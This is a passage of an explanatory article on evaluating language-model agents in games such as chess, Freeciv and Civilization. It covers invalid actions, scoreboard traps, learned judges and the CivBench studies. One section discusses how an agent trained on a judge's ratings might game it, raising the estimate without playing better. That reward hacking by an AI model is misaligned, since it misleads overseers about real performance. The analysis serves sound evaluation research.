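| Plan-and-Act | 23.3% | 28.3 | 21.7 | 54.0% |
| BeamSGG-ReflAct | 24.9% | 21.6 | 16.2 | 63.5% |
| SGG-ReflAct | 27.7% | 20.8 | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| ReflAct | 34.2% | 20.2 | 13.3 | 55.5% |
| ReAct | 35.3% | 22.6 | 14.6 | 59.2% |

NoThinking has the lowest invalid-action rate but also the lowest success rate. ReflAct takes the fewest actions, and SGG-ReflAct solves the most tasks. NoThinking had more commands accepted per task than SGG-ReflAct, so its low invalid-action rate did not come from doing less.

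Jung and Jung conclude that a low invalid-action rate is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Their table does not quite support "necessary", since ReAct had the highest invalid-action rate and still solved more tasks than three of the other methods. The two measures are more consistent with the weaker Llama model, where SGG-ReflAct had both the lowest invalid-action rate (29.9 percent) and the highest success rate (33.6 percent). Even with that model, Plan-and-Act had fewer invalid actions than ReAct but solved fewer tasks.

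The number of actions is also an unclear sign of quality, because a low count can mean that the agent was efficient or that it failed early. An episode ends when the agent solves the task or gives ten consecutive commands that the simulator cannot interpret.

### When the interface lists the legal moves

An evaluator can prevent most invalid actions by listing the legal moves and asking the model to choose one. If the interface accepts only those moves, every agent's valid-action rate is 100 percent, so the rate cannot be used to compare agents.

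*Legal Is Not Good* shows that restricting a weak player to legal moves may do little to improve its play. When the two small models answered in free text, about 98 percent of their decisions were malformed or illegal, and they won no games. When they could choose only legal moves, they made no invalid ones. Their opponent picked legal moves at random, so it also had a perfect valid-action rate without using any strategy. Against it, the Llama model won 5 of 50 games, lost 37 and drew 8, while the Ministral model won 1, lost 47 and drew 2.

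Listing the legal actions can lead a model to analyze less. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that models given the legal chess moves often skipped their analysis and simply named one. Without the list, they examined the options piece by piece and in some positions found a better move, which the paper illustrates with a position played by Qwen3. Models still performed better overall with the list, so the lost analysis seems to have mattered less than the avoided errors.

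*LLM CHESS* (2025) lets the model request the board or the list of legal moves before it plays, so using the list is one of the model's own decisions. After an unreadable reply, the harness repeats the available commands. After an illegal move, it names the move and the position. An evaluator who logs these messages can count the two kinds of error separately.

Listing every valid action can be impractical in long games. Slay the Spire usually offers a handful of cards and targets, but a late turn in Civilization has options for every unit and city. A list of 200 moves at five tokens each would add 1,000 tokens to every request. If the list changes at each step, the provider cannot read it from the cache, and at GPT-6 Astra's input price it would add $1 per 100 steps. The harness can shorten the list by showing options for one unit at a time, but it then makes part of the agent's decision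 by choosing the unit.

### The price of a mistake

Depending on the evaluation, an invalid action can have no effect or lose the agent the game. GameWorld's harness sends nothing to the game. The BALROG harness makes a default move instead, which in NetHack may take the character to an unintended place. In *Legal Is Not Good*, an invalid decision ends the player's turn. ScienceWorld agents lose a step from their budget if the harness cannot find an action in the reply.

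Chess tests can be harsher. In *Game Arena* (2026), the model gets no list of legal moves and no explanation of what was wrong with a rejected one. It has three retries, and after a fourth failed attempt it loses the game. How much the retries help depends on the error rate. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of being invalid, then

chance of forfeiting a game = 1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ⁿ

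where *k* is the number of attempts allowed per move and *n* the number of moves. For a game of 40 moves:

| Invalid attempts | Forfeits with one attempt | Forfeits with four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | < 0.1% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 40% | Nearly 100% | 65% |

With one attempt per move, a model that makes an illegal move 1% of the time would forfeit a third of its games. With four attempts, even a model with a 10% error rate would almost always finish. But real errors are not independent. A model that has misread the position may propose the same illegal move four times, and the ScienceWorld agents often repeated rejected actions. Forfeits with retries are therefore likely to be more common than the formula suggests.

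Allowing retries also means the valid-action rate can be calculated in several ways. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and proposes a valid action on the first attempt for 80 of them and on the second attempt for the other 20, for a total of 120 proposals. Its valid-action rate is 80 percent for first attempts, 83 percent for all proposals and 100 percent for completed decisions. Only the first-attempt rate is easy to compare with the rate from a test without retries.

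A retry that uses no step in the game still uses tokens. If each request costs 2.9 cents, 120 requests that produce 100 completed decisions cost $3.48. Dividing that total by all 120 proposals gives $2.90 per 100, which hides the cost of the retries.

### Part of the skill or a fault of the interface

Some researchers want invalid actions to count against the agent. *Game Arena* withholds the legal moves so that the model has to work them out, since playing chess well requires knowing how the pieces move. BalatroBench tests how well models carry out game actions through tool calls. This ability also matters when agents are used for real work, because a good plan is useless if the agent cannot issue the commands.

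The opposing argument is that formatting errors can hide good play. If two models understand a game equally well, a test that penalizes malformed commands will give a higher rank to the one with more training in that command format. Researchers who want to compare strategy therefore have good reason to correct minor formatting errors, allow retries or list the legal moves.

Whether an error should count against the agent depends on whether it would also be a mistake for a human player. Trying to buy a card without enough money would be a mistake, as would moving a piece illegally. An unfinished tool call would not, so an evaluator interested in strategy should correct it or at least count it separately. How to treat mouse errors depends on the purpose of the test. They matter if the agent is supposed to operate a computer, but they make it harder to measure whether the agent understands Slay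 the Spire.

Qwen 3.7 Max's results show how much this choice can affect a score. The model won more games of Chinese chess with a full view of the board than most of the other models, although it forfeited 25.5 percent of its trials through invalid or missing commands. If it had won those trials at the same rate as the rest, its win rate would have been about a third higher (1 ÷ 0.745 = 1.34). This estimate is rough because the forfeits may have happened in harder positions. Replaying those positions with a list of legal moves would give a better estimate.

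## Freeciv and positions where the higher score is worse

A valid action can still be a bad move, and its effects may take dozens of turns to appear. Judging the move sooner by the current score can be misleading. In Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, a player who invests in growth may have fewer points for a while than one who does not. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, studied pairs of positions where the one with the higher current score leads to a worse outcome later. They call such a pair a *scoreboard trap*.

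In the Freeciv games, the agent controls one of four players on a map of 1,000 tiles. The other three are the game's built-in computer players, and a full game lasts 120 turns.

### How a good move can lower the score

The scoring code of Freeciv (2003), from an earlier version than the one in the study, contains this formula, apart from points for a spaceship late in the game:

score = citizens + 2 × technologies + 5 × wonders + culture ÷ 50 + units built ÷ 10 + units killed ÷ 3

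Most of Freeciv's points, unlike many of NetHack's, are for things that help a player win. But the formula counts what the player has now and doesn't include how fast the player is growing.

Suppose two players each have one city with four citizens. The first keeps all four at home, while the second trains Settlers, the unit that founds new cities. Under civ2civ3, the ruleset the study mainly uses, training Settlers takes two citizens and 30 units of production, according to Freeciv's guide to these rules, so the second player's score immediately falls by 2. The Settlers then become the new city's first citizen, as the Freeciv Wiki explains for the older classic rules, which leaves the player 1 point behind. The old city needs 20 surplus food to grow back to four citizens. By then the first player's city will probably have gained a citizen, so the scores are about level, but the second player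 has two cities that can grow and do research. An evaluator who compared the scores before the Settlers founded the city would probably have ranked the players wrongly.

Research can have the same effect. A library earns few or no points itself, but it increases a city's research by 50%, and each new technology is worth 2 points. A player who puts the production towards a wonder instead gets 5 points as soon as it is finished.

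Liu and colleagues count traps without sorting them by cause, so we don't know how many come from settling or research. Under the classic rules, building Settlers uses only one citizen. Iksp (2014) points out in the forum post *Test of influence of settlers' pop(ulation)_cost=2 on AI* that this is a very good trade, since the new city immediately works two tiles. Yet traps are about as common under the classic rules as under civ2civ3, so the number of citizens Settlers use is unlikely to be the main cause.

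### Saving a position and playing it out

To find out which position is really better, Liu and colleagues built CivHarness, a system that saves a Freeciv game and continues it several times from the same point. They measured traps as follows:

1. CivHarness saves positions every five turns, from turn 10 to turn 115, in 40 games.
2. From each position, Freeciv's built-in players play on to turn 120. They do this eight times with different random seeds.
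3. The player's average final score over the eight continuations is the position's *outcome*.
4. The researchers pair positions from different games that are at most ten turns apart. They keep a pair if its outcomes differ by more than twice their combined standard error, a measure of how much the averages could vary by luck.

Position A and position B form a trap if

current score of A > current score of B, but outcome of A < outcome of B

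and the trap rate is

trap rate = 100 × traps ÷ kept pairs with different current scores

Of about 58,000 such pairs under civ2civ3, 26 percent were traps. The rate was 27 percent under the classic rules.

These positions come from different games, so some players may have had better land than others. CivHarness can also remove this difference by restoring a position and letting an agent make different decisions from it. Liu and colleagues compared runs that started from the same position and had reached the same turn. The agent itself played these runs to the end, and they counted pairs whose final scores differed by at least six points.

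| Turn | Traps, same start | Traps, different starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 23% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 18% | 11% |
| 50–69 | 22% | 4% |
| 70–89 | 10% | 2% |
| 90–119 | 7% | 1% |

From turn 30 on, traps were more common between runs with the same start than between runs with different starts. A player with good land tends to be ahead both now and later, so comparing different starts makes the current score look like a better predictor than it is. Giving every agent in an evaluation the same seed is otherwise good practice, but it removes this luck, so the current score predicts the final score less well.

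Some of the same-start traps may be bad luck, however, because each position was continued only once. A player who was truly ahead could still lose six points to an unlucky war. Averaging several continuations from each position would show how many of the traps remain.

### Traps in eight games

Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement in seven other games, using a current score and an outcome suited to each.

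| Game | Current score | Outcome | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | Average result | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | Final victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces on the board | Average result | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points compared with the table | Final penalty points | 18% |
| Freeciv | Game score | Final game score | 26% |
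| 2048 | Game score | Final game score | 31% |
| Go, 9×9 board | Area controlled | Final lead in area | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | Final lead in discs | 68% |

The disc count in Othello predicts the winner less accurately than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time. A large lead in discs often leaves a player with few good moves, and the opponent can flip many of those discs later.

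The order of the other games is less reliable. Stockfish with deliberate noise continued the games in chess, random players did so in Hearts, and greedy programs did so in Catan and 2048. A Hearts position that is good for someone playing at random may be bad for an expert. The number of continuations per position also varied, from 8 to 100. More continuations make the averages more precise, so closer pairs pass the test, and those pairs are probably more likely to be traps.

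The rate also changes as the game advances:

| Game | 10–20% of the game | 40–50% | 70–80% | 90–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 5% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Catan | 16% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chess | 19% | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| Hearts | 18% | 22% | 8% | 4% |
| Freeciv | 49% | 29% | 18% | 8% |
| 2048 | 37% | 29% | 32% | 19% |
| Go, 9×9 board | 13% | 58% | 30% | 15% |
| Othello | 50% | 69% | 47% | 33% |

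In the first tenth of a Freeciv game, the trap rate is 55 percent, so the score predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss. The rate then falls steadily, partly because Liu and colleagues define the outcome as the score at turn 120. At that turn, the current score and the outcome are the same number, so no traps are possible. The low rate near the end does not mean that the leader at turn 110 would still be ahead at turn 200.

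### Language models follow the score

An evaluator might ask a language model which of two positions is better. Liu and colleagues gave models a text description of each position, with every player's score and the evaluated player's gold, technologies, cities and units. They tested five OpenAI models and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 300 traps and 300 other pairs. Here are four of the models, next to the researchers' own judge, CivTelescope:

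| Judge | Traps | Traps, after a warning | Other pairs | Traps, classic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the higher score | 0% | – | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | – | 76.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.2% | 34.7% | 80.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 37.8% | 80.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.3% | 37.8% | 81.8% | 48.8% |
| CivTelescope | 77.5% | – | 87.8% | 59.2% |

All six models were 16 to 24 percentage points below chance on traps. They did well on the other pairs, so they were evidently relying on the score or on features correlated with it. A sentence in the prompt warning that the score can be misleading helped only a little.

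The models may also underestimate how much a civilisation can grow. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and had built-in players continue each one 1,000 times to turn 210. It asked 24 language models to forecast quantities in these games and, as part of each forecast, to give a value that the result should exceed at most a quarter of the time. At turn 210, the results exceeded that value 56 percent of the time. A model that expects too little growth will tend to undervalue a new city. However, the models ran with as little reasoning as possible, so these may not be their best forecasts.

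The problem varies more in simpler games. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 81 percent of Othello traps correctly but only 49 percent of the other pairs, so it seems to have overapplied the principle that a lead in discs can be bad. In chess, it was the only one of five models to do better than chance on traps.

### A judge trained on outcomes

CivTelescope is Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 10,800 pairs of positions. The researchers trained it to pick the position in each pair that had led to the higher final score, which they knew from continuations or from the agent's own runs. When they test it, they show it each pair twice, in opposite orders, because a model may favour whichever position comes first.

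On games it had not seen, CivTelescope ranked 77.5 percent of traps correctly, 2.3 to 3.0 times as many as the untrained models. To check that this improvement came from training on real outcomes, the researchers trained two more judges on the same smaller set of pairs, one using the real outcomes and the other using GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. The first ranked 61 percent of traps correctly and the second 39 percent, so the second had mostly picked up GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes. CivTelescope also uses information in the position other than the scores, since it still got 69 percent right when the researchers hid all of them.

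Half of the test pairs are traps, which is more than an evaluator would normally meet. For a more realistic mix,

accuracy = trap rate × accuracy on traps + (1 − trap rate) × accuracy on other pairs

If 26 percent of pairs were traps, in which the higher-scoring position is worse, CivTelescope would be right 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the score and 69 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The score does better than CivTelescope when fewer than about 14 percent of pairs are traps, as in the last fifth of a Freeciv game. This estimate assumes that CivTelescope is equally accurate throughout the game, which overstates its accuracy in the opening. In turns 10 to 29 of the agent's full games, CivTelescope's ranking had a correlation of about 0.1 with the final ranking, compared with 0.35 for the score.

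CivTelescope transfers to new starting positions better than to new rules. Under the classic rules, it ranked 59 percent of traps correctly. GPT-6 Astra got 49 percent on a smaller sample, and the difference between CivTelescope and the best of the five OpenAI models could be due to chance. On the other pairs, CivTelescope's accuracy fell to 74 percent, below the untrained Qwen model's 82 percent. At those accuracies, it is more accurate than the game score only if more than 30 percent of pairs are traps. An evaluator who changes the rules should probably train a new judge.

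### Training agents on score, result or judge

Liu and colleagues then used the judge to train an agent, the small open model Qwen3-8B. They call the method CivMarshmallow, after the psychological test of whether children can wait for a larger treat. The agent first trains on the last 20 turns of the game, then the last 40, then 80 and finally all 120. The researchers compared three rewards: the final score alone, the current score during the game, and CivTelescope's assessment of each position.

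CivTelescope turns that opinion into a number by comparing the position with four reference positions whose final scores are known. If these ended with 10, 20, 30 and 40 points and the judge gives the new position an average 50 percent chance of doing better, its estimated final score is 25. A decision earns credit when the estimate rises afterwards, and the calculation also includes the real final score at the end.

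In the mixed rewards, the judge takes over during the game. Its weight at turn *u* is

judge's weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*u* − 35) ÷ 5))

which gives 5 percent at turn 20, 50 percent at turn 35 and 95 percent at turn 50. The first four result columns show how many points the agent gained in each stage of training, on average over three repetitions. The last two describe full games after all the training.

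| Reward | Last 20 turns | Last 40 | Last 80 | All 120 | Final score | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Current score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Current score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.35 | 4.0% |

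The judge helped most in the stage with 80 turns left, where the agent trained with it gained 77 percent more than the one trained on the final score. Traps are common in that part of the game, and the judge can already distinguish between positions. But the agent trained with the judge had gained less in the previous stage, so some of its progress may have been catching up.

The mixtures also had the largest gains in the full game, but the best one ended with 23.35 points and the agent trained on the current score with 23.29, a difference too small to be meaningful. The judge's agent and both mixtures began the last stage from the same trained models, so subtracting each one's gain from its final score should give the same starting score, but it gives 18.5, 17.2 and 18.2. The study is therefore good evidence that the judge is useful in the middle of the game, but not that it produces a better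 player overall.

In the same experiment, too, a higher share of valid actions did not always mean a higher score. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 7.4 points, and the game interface rejected 6 percent of its decisions. The best prompt-only agent scored 13.2, although the interface rejected 42 percent of its decisions. After training, the agents scored 21 to 23 points and made almost no invalid decisions.

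### Who plays on, and for how long

The outcome of a position depends on who plays it. An army ready to attack may help the agent that planned the war much more than a computer player that leaves it at home. Freeciv's built-in players also seem much better than Qwen3-8B at building an empire. The untrained model ended with about 41 points when it took over a saved game at turn 40, but only 7 when it played from the beginning. A large empire may therefore do well if the built-in players continue the game but poorly if the agent does.

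Having the agent itself play on would be more relevant, but it would be expensive. The 26 percent figure alone required about 7,000 continuations (40 games × 22 positions × 8). Built-in players use no tokens, whereas a language model would have to be paid for every turn. The runs with a shared start are a useful check because the agent did continue those, and traps still occurred.

Liu and colleagues also measured traps in games of 60, 70 and 80 turns, and concluded that the score predicts less well in longer games. As length increased, the correlation between current and final score fell from 0.81 to 0.53 to 0.12, and the trap rate rose from 30 to 31 to 54 percent. Their conclusion is plausible, but there were only ten games of each length, and the trap rate in the larger set of 120-turn games was only 26 percent. Early leads in score can also last, as in Civilization VI, where *CivBench*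 (2026) found that the strongest runs pulled ahead after about turn 50 and stayed ahead to the end.

### Whether an agent can game the judge

An agent trained on a judge's ratings may learn to reach positions that the judge overrates. CivTelescope takes gold, technologies, cities and units as input, so an agent might learn to found many cities that it cannot defend. Liu and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but the agent trained on the judge alone lost its whole civilisation in 9.7 percent of games, more than twice as often as the agents trained on the current or the final score.

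In another test, they replaced the real final score with the judge's estimate of the final position. The agent's real score did not improve during the stage with 40 turns left. This could mean that the agent learned to raise the estimate without playing better, or that the estimate was too crude to learn from. Plotting the estimate alongside the real score would help distinguish these explanations.

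The estimate can also depend heavily on the reference positions. In one repetition, replacing four references that ranged from 7 to 33 points with four that ranged from 2 to 36 turned a slow decline in the agent's score into a slow improvement. The researchers update the references as the agent improves, and accept a new set only if it ranks recent runs reasonably well. Keeping the real final score in the reward is probably the more important safeguard.

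Official scores have the same weakness. According to a comment in Freeciv's scoring code, the developers stopped giving points for happy citizens because players could manipulate them too easily at the end of a turn.

### Reading the score at a step limit

If the limit is the real end of the game and the agent knows about it, the score at that point is a fair result. Under Freeciv's own rules, the side with the most points wins when a game reaches its last turn. In that case, an agent that founds a city two turns before the end has made a mistake.

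Many evaluations stop at a step limit only to save money, while the agent plays as if the game will continue. The final score is then too low for an agent whose investments have not yet produced their benefits. In the middle of the 120-turn Freeciv games, ranking players by score would misorder 28 or 29 percent of the clearly different pairs. Playing more games averages out luck but does not correct this error, because an agent that always expands early will always look worse than it should at turn 40.

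A step limit stops agents at different turns, as in Civilization V, so evaluators should compare scores at the same turn. Recording scores at several turns also shows whether the ranking was still changing when the run stopped.

If the game allows it, evaluators can save each agent's last position and have the same built-in player continue it several times. The average result is a better measure of what the agent built, although it favours positions that suit the built-in player. Evaluators can also estimate each position's chance of winning from a large collection of complete games.

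## Full games of Civilization

In 2026, two groups of researchers had language models play full games of Civilization, and both named their test CivBench. The April *CivBench*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, uses Civilization V and makes a turn-by-turn estimate of each player's chance of winning. The September *CivBench*, by Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, uses Civilization VI and examines which information the agents asked for and whether they carried out their plans. The company ClashAI also runs Freeciv matches under the same name.

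### Civilization VI through 76 tools

In the September study, a single agent plays against the game's built-in opponents. It acts by calling tools, for example to move a unit or list rival civilisations. Of the 76 tools, 27 return information, and most of the others control units, cities, research, government and diplomacy.

The agent sees only the information it requests, whereas a person playing Civilization sees the map, the scores and many warnings without asking. A program converts the game's response into text without using another language model, so the same request in the same position always returns the same text. The general overview shows the agent's income and how its score compares with its rivals'. The agent has to call a separate tool to find out how close a rival is to winning.

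Civilization VI has six kinds of victory: science, culture, domination, religion, diplomacy and score. A rival can win in several of these ways without attacking the agent.

The agents played two scenarios. Ground Control is an ordinary game at Prince difficulty. Snowflake is played at the harder King difficulty, on a small map with six arms, and allows only a military victory. All agents received the same playbook, more than 200 lines of advice that the researchers had refined over ten games. The advice includes having four or five cities by turn 100, keeping a diary with concrete plans for the next 5 to 10 turns, and checking diplomacy, religion and all six kinds of victory every 20 turns.

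A run is *admissible* if it meets three conditions:

- it uses the fixed versions of the scenario, playbook and harness
- it reaches the end of the game or the scenario's turn limit
- its tool-call logs are complete enough to recalculate every measure

Before the researchers built the present harness, only 4 of 19 development runs reached a natural end, so they needed some rule for excluding unfinished runs. But a run can also stop early because the agent got stuck, and excluding it would then hide the agent's failure. Evaluators who use such a rule should report how many runs they excluded and why.

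### Three wins in 23 runs

The study has 23 admissible runs, 19 of them on Ground Control, all played in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of six. GPT-5.4 lost all eight, and Kimi K2.5 lost its only run. All three wins were science victories on Ground Control.

These results do not show that any model is better than another. There are 1,771 ways to distribute three wins among 23 runs, and in 939 of them the split between the four models is at least as improbable as the observed one. Chance alone would produce such a split 53 percent of the time (p = 0.530). Even if all three wins had been Claude's, the same test would have given p = 0.17.

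The researchers also compared the agents by

normalised score = agent's score ÷ winner's score at the end of the game

Another measure divides the agent's points by the winner's, so a winning agent gets 1. The models did not differ reliably on this measure either (p = 0.594). Part of the problem is that the result depends on the winner's points. An agent with 400 points gets 0.8 if the winner has 500 and 0.5 if the winner has 800, although it may have played equally well in both games. A player can also win without having the most points, so a losing agent could get more than 1.

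Scores at the same turn look more informative. At turn 150, Claude averaged 394 points, Gemini 416 and GPT-5.4 320, each plus or minus about 85. GPT-5.4's lower average may reflect a real difference, but it would take more runs to be sure.

### Which measures separate the models

To find out which measures could distinguish models at all, the researchers compared the variation between models with the variation between runs of the same model:

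ICC = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance within models)

ICC stands for *intraclass correlation*. It is close to 1 if a model's runs resemble each other and differ from those of other models. It is close to 0 if knowing the model tells you almost nothing about the result. Estimates from small samples can even be negative, when the models' averages are closer together than the variation within models would lead one to expect. These are some of the results on Ground Control:

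| Measure | ICC | p |
|---|---|---|
| Map explored by turn 100 | 0.717 | 0.007 |
| Map explored by turn 50 | 0.458 | 0.011 |
| Turns played | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| Science at the end | 0.039 | 0.527 |
| Cities at turn 100 | −0.124 | 0.343 |
| Cities at the end | −0.170 | 0.872 |

The researchers report that final score also had an ICC near zero or below, though their table has no row for it. Two runs of the same model often ended very differently. The final number of cities had a standard deviation of 2.2 between runs of one model, compared with 0.6 between the models' averages. The final result depends on hundreds of decisions and the actions of several opponents, so an early war can easily matter more than which model is playing.

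Exploration probably depends on the simpler habit of following the playbook's advice to set a scout to explore automatically. A model with this habit will do so in most of its games.

The exploration result needs confirmation because the researchers tested 13 measures. If none of them differed between models and the tests were independent, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that at least one reached p = 0.0065, the unrounded value for exploration by turn 100. A high ICC also does not make something a good measure of play, since the average length of a diary entry might separate the models even better.

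### How often agents check on their rivals

The first of the two behavioural measures in the September *CivBench* is

monitoring rate = 100 × monitoring calls ÷ all calls except infrastructure calls

The Proactive Monitoring Rate is the percentage of a model's calls that request information about the wider game, such as diplomacy or progress towards victory. Infrastructure calls, such as ending the turn, do not count. The models' rates ranged from 0.96 to 2.13 percent.

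An agent that followed the playbook exactly could have a similarly low rate. In a game with 300 turns and 5,000 counted calls, making the three recommended checks every 20 turns would take 45 calls, or 0.9 percent. The rate also falls as an empire grows, even if the agent checks on its rivals just as often, because more units and cities need orders.

The playbook recommends checking victory progress every 20 turns, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns, or about 4 to 10 times per game.

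The researchers then looked at the 20 defeats. In all of them, the victory-progress tool would have shown the threat from a rival at least 20 turns before the end. In 8, the agent did not use the tool in those last 20 turns, though it may have used it earlier. (An earlier abstract of the September *CivBench* gives 7 defeats rather than 8.)

An agent that checks once every *N* turns, regardless of what is happening, has a 20 ÷ *N* chance of checking in the last 20 turns. That chance is 67 percent for 30-turn intervals and 27 percent for 75-turn intervals. The agents checked in the last 20 turns of 12 of the 20 defeats, or 60 percent, which is within that range. They seem to have kept to their slow routine instead of checking more often as the end approached. The overall monitoring rate did not rise late in the game either.

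More checking might not have saved them, since the other 12 agents did check and still lost, and the researchers don't claim that it would have. Liam Wilkinson's *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a game in which the agent had a strong trade network and was close to a diplomatic victory, but failed to notice the spread of French culture for about a hundred turns. By the time it recognised the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop France. It destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons on turn 305, but France still won.

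### Valid calls and missing questions

An agent can lose this way even if all its actions are valid. Suppose two agents each make 5,000 calls and the game accepts all of them. One agent uses 15 of its calls to check victory progress, while the other uses 15 to list its own units again. Both have a valid-action rate of 100 percent, because the rate covers only the calls an agent makes and not the checks it omits.

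To detect such omissions, an evaluator needs to decide in advance what the agent should find out and by when. The evaluator can use the playbook's 20-turn schedule as a standard, or the game's records, which show when a rival's progress first became visible.

The harness could also display a warning automatically whenever a rival comes close to winning. The September researchers suggest interfaces of this kind but have not tested them. Playing the same scenarios with and without the warning would show how much the missing information hurt the agents' results. If they lost just as often with the warning, their main weakness would be how they respond to a threat.

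### Whether agents carry out their plans

The second behavioural measure uses the plans in the agents' diaries:

plan-execution rate = 100 × (plans carried out + ½ × plans partly carried out) ÷ all plans

The researchers call it RAG@10, for "Reflection–Action Gap" within ten turns, although a higher value means a smaller gap. Typical plans the agents failed to carry out in time were founding a second city and checking victory progress.

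Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, extracted the plans from the diaries and judged whether the agent had carried them out. One of the researchers independently judged 100 of the plans and agreed with the model on 92. The table shows the share of plans carried out within 5, 10 or 20 turns. The study gives only the total number of plans, but the numbers for each model can be calculated from the percentages.

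| Model | Plans | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| All | 142 | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

Gemini had only 19 plans, so a different outcome for one of them would change its rate by about 5 percentage points. The plans also come from a non-random selection of diary entries. The differences between the models are therefore uncertain, but all three left many of their plans undone.

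Some of those plans were only late. Claude's rate rose by 9 points between turns 10 and 20, while Gemini's rose by less than 3. Other plans may have been worth dropping. An agent that planned a library and then came under attack would be right to train soldiers instead, but it would lose credit for the library. Also judging whether each unfinished plan still made sense would separate plans the agent sensibly dropped from those it forgot.

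An agent could also raise its rate by planning only easy things, so a higher rate need not mean better play. Claude had the lowest rate and two of the three wins, but there were far too few games to suggest that ignoring plans helps.

The researchers describe both behavioural results as failures to follow instructions, not as proof that the models lack the ability. The agents had been told to monitor their rivals and write down plans, so the results may not carry over to agents without the playbook. The study also did not test a simple scripted player with the same tools, which would have shown how much monitoring even a crude strategy involves.

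Each game took 2 to 8 hours and cost between $31 and $229 in model fees, so the 23 games together cost between about $700 and $5,300.

### Civilization V with the computer moving the units

The April *CivBench* gives the language model much less to do. It runs Civilization V with Vox Populi, a player-made modification that greatly improves the built-in opponents. On each turn, the model receives a written report on the game and chooses a kind of victory to aim for, the next technology and the next social policy. It can also adjust 34 priorities, such as expansion or attack, and set its attitude towards each rival. The built-in AI then moves the units and runs the cities to match.

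The April test mainly measures how a model uses information it already has. The model does not have to control a mouse, which caused much trouble for the agents that played Civilization V from the screen. The report also shows every turn how far the players have got towards each kind of victory, so the monitoring problem of the September test cannot arise in the same form. The results depend partly on the built-in AI, since the model may not be able to predict exactly what that AI will do with a setting such as "offense = 75".

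Seven models took part in 307 eight-player games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.5. Each model played in two set-ups. In the *Simple* set-up, the model reads the full report itself. In the *Briefed* set-up, GPT-OSS-120B first summarises the details about cities, armies and events, and the playing model can tell it what to focus on.

The researchers added two baselines. One is the complete built-in AI of Vox Populi. The other is a "null" player, in which the same AI moves the units, but all strategic settings stay at their defaults and technologies and policies are chosen at random.

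### Estimating the winner before the end

An eight-player game has one winner, so an average player wins one game in eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 28 games in each set-up. An average player would win 3.5 of them, with a standard deviation of about 1.75. If one set-up halved the chance of winning, expected wins would fall by less than two, a drop too small to distinguish from bad luck.

The researchers therefore trained several programs to estimate each player's chance of winning from the position on a given turn. They used data from 551 games: the 307 with language models, 50 with null players and 194 that the built-in AI played against itself. The programs use 23 features of the position, such as population, income and how many technologies the player is behind the leader. The main program is a small neural network that evaluates all eight players together, so that their estimated chances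 of winning add up to 100 percent.

For each player, the researchers then average the estimates over the game and give later turns more weight:

standing = sum of (progress of the game × estimated chance of winning) ÷ sum of progress

Progress runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Suppose a player's estimated chances are 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent at a quarter, half, three quarters and the end of the game. The plain average is 32.5 percent, and the average weighted by progress is 41 percent.

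The player with the best standing does not always win, so the researchers corrected the standings in 146 of the 551 games (26.5 percent) to put the actual winner first. Leaving out this correction made little difference to the final ranking. The researchers also adjusted for the civilisation each player received, since some are stronger than others.

Finally, they turned the standings into Elo ratings, which are familiar from chess. On the usual scale,

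chance that A does better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

The standings in an eight-player game give 28 pairwise comparisons, while the win alone gives only seven, between the winner and each other player. The 28 comparisons are not independent, because one disastrous war can lower a player's standing against everyone at once, but they still provide considerably more information than a win or a loss.

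### Three tests of the estimate

An estimate like this is useful only if it really says something about winning. The researchers tested it in three ways.

They first tested the program's predictions on games left out of its training. The table shows the *AUC* and the *log loss*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen position of an eventual winner gets a higher estimate than one of a loser, so guessing gives 0.5. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes, and lower is better. For the last two columns, the researchers trained the program on one kind of game, either with or without language models, and tested it on the other.

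| Estimate based on | AUC | Log loss | AUC, other kind of game | Log loss, other kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.500 | 0.377 |
| Game score | 0.825 | 0.291 | 0.813 | 0.297 |
| Simple regression on the features | 0.841 | 0.280 | 0.828 | 0.290 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.260 | 0.844 | 0.278 |

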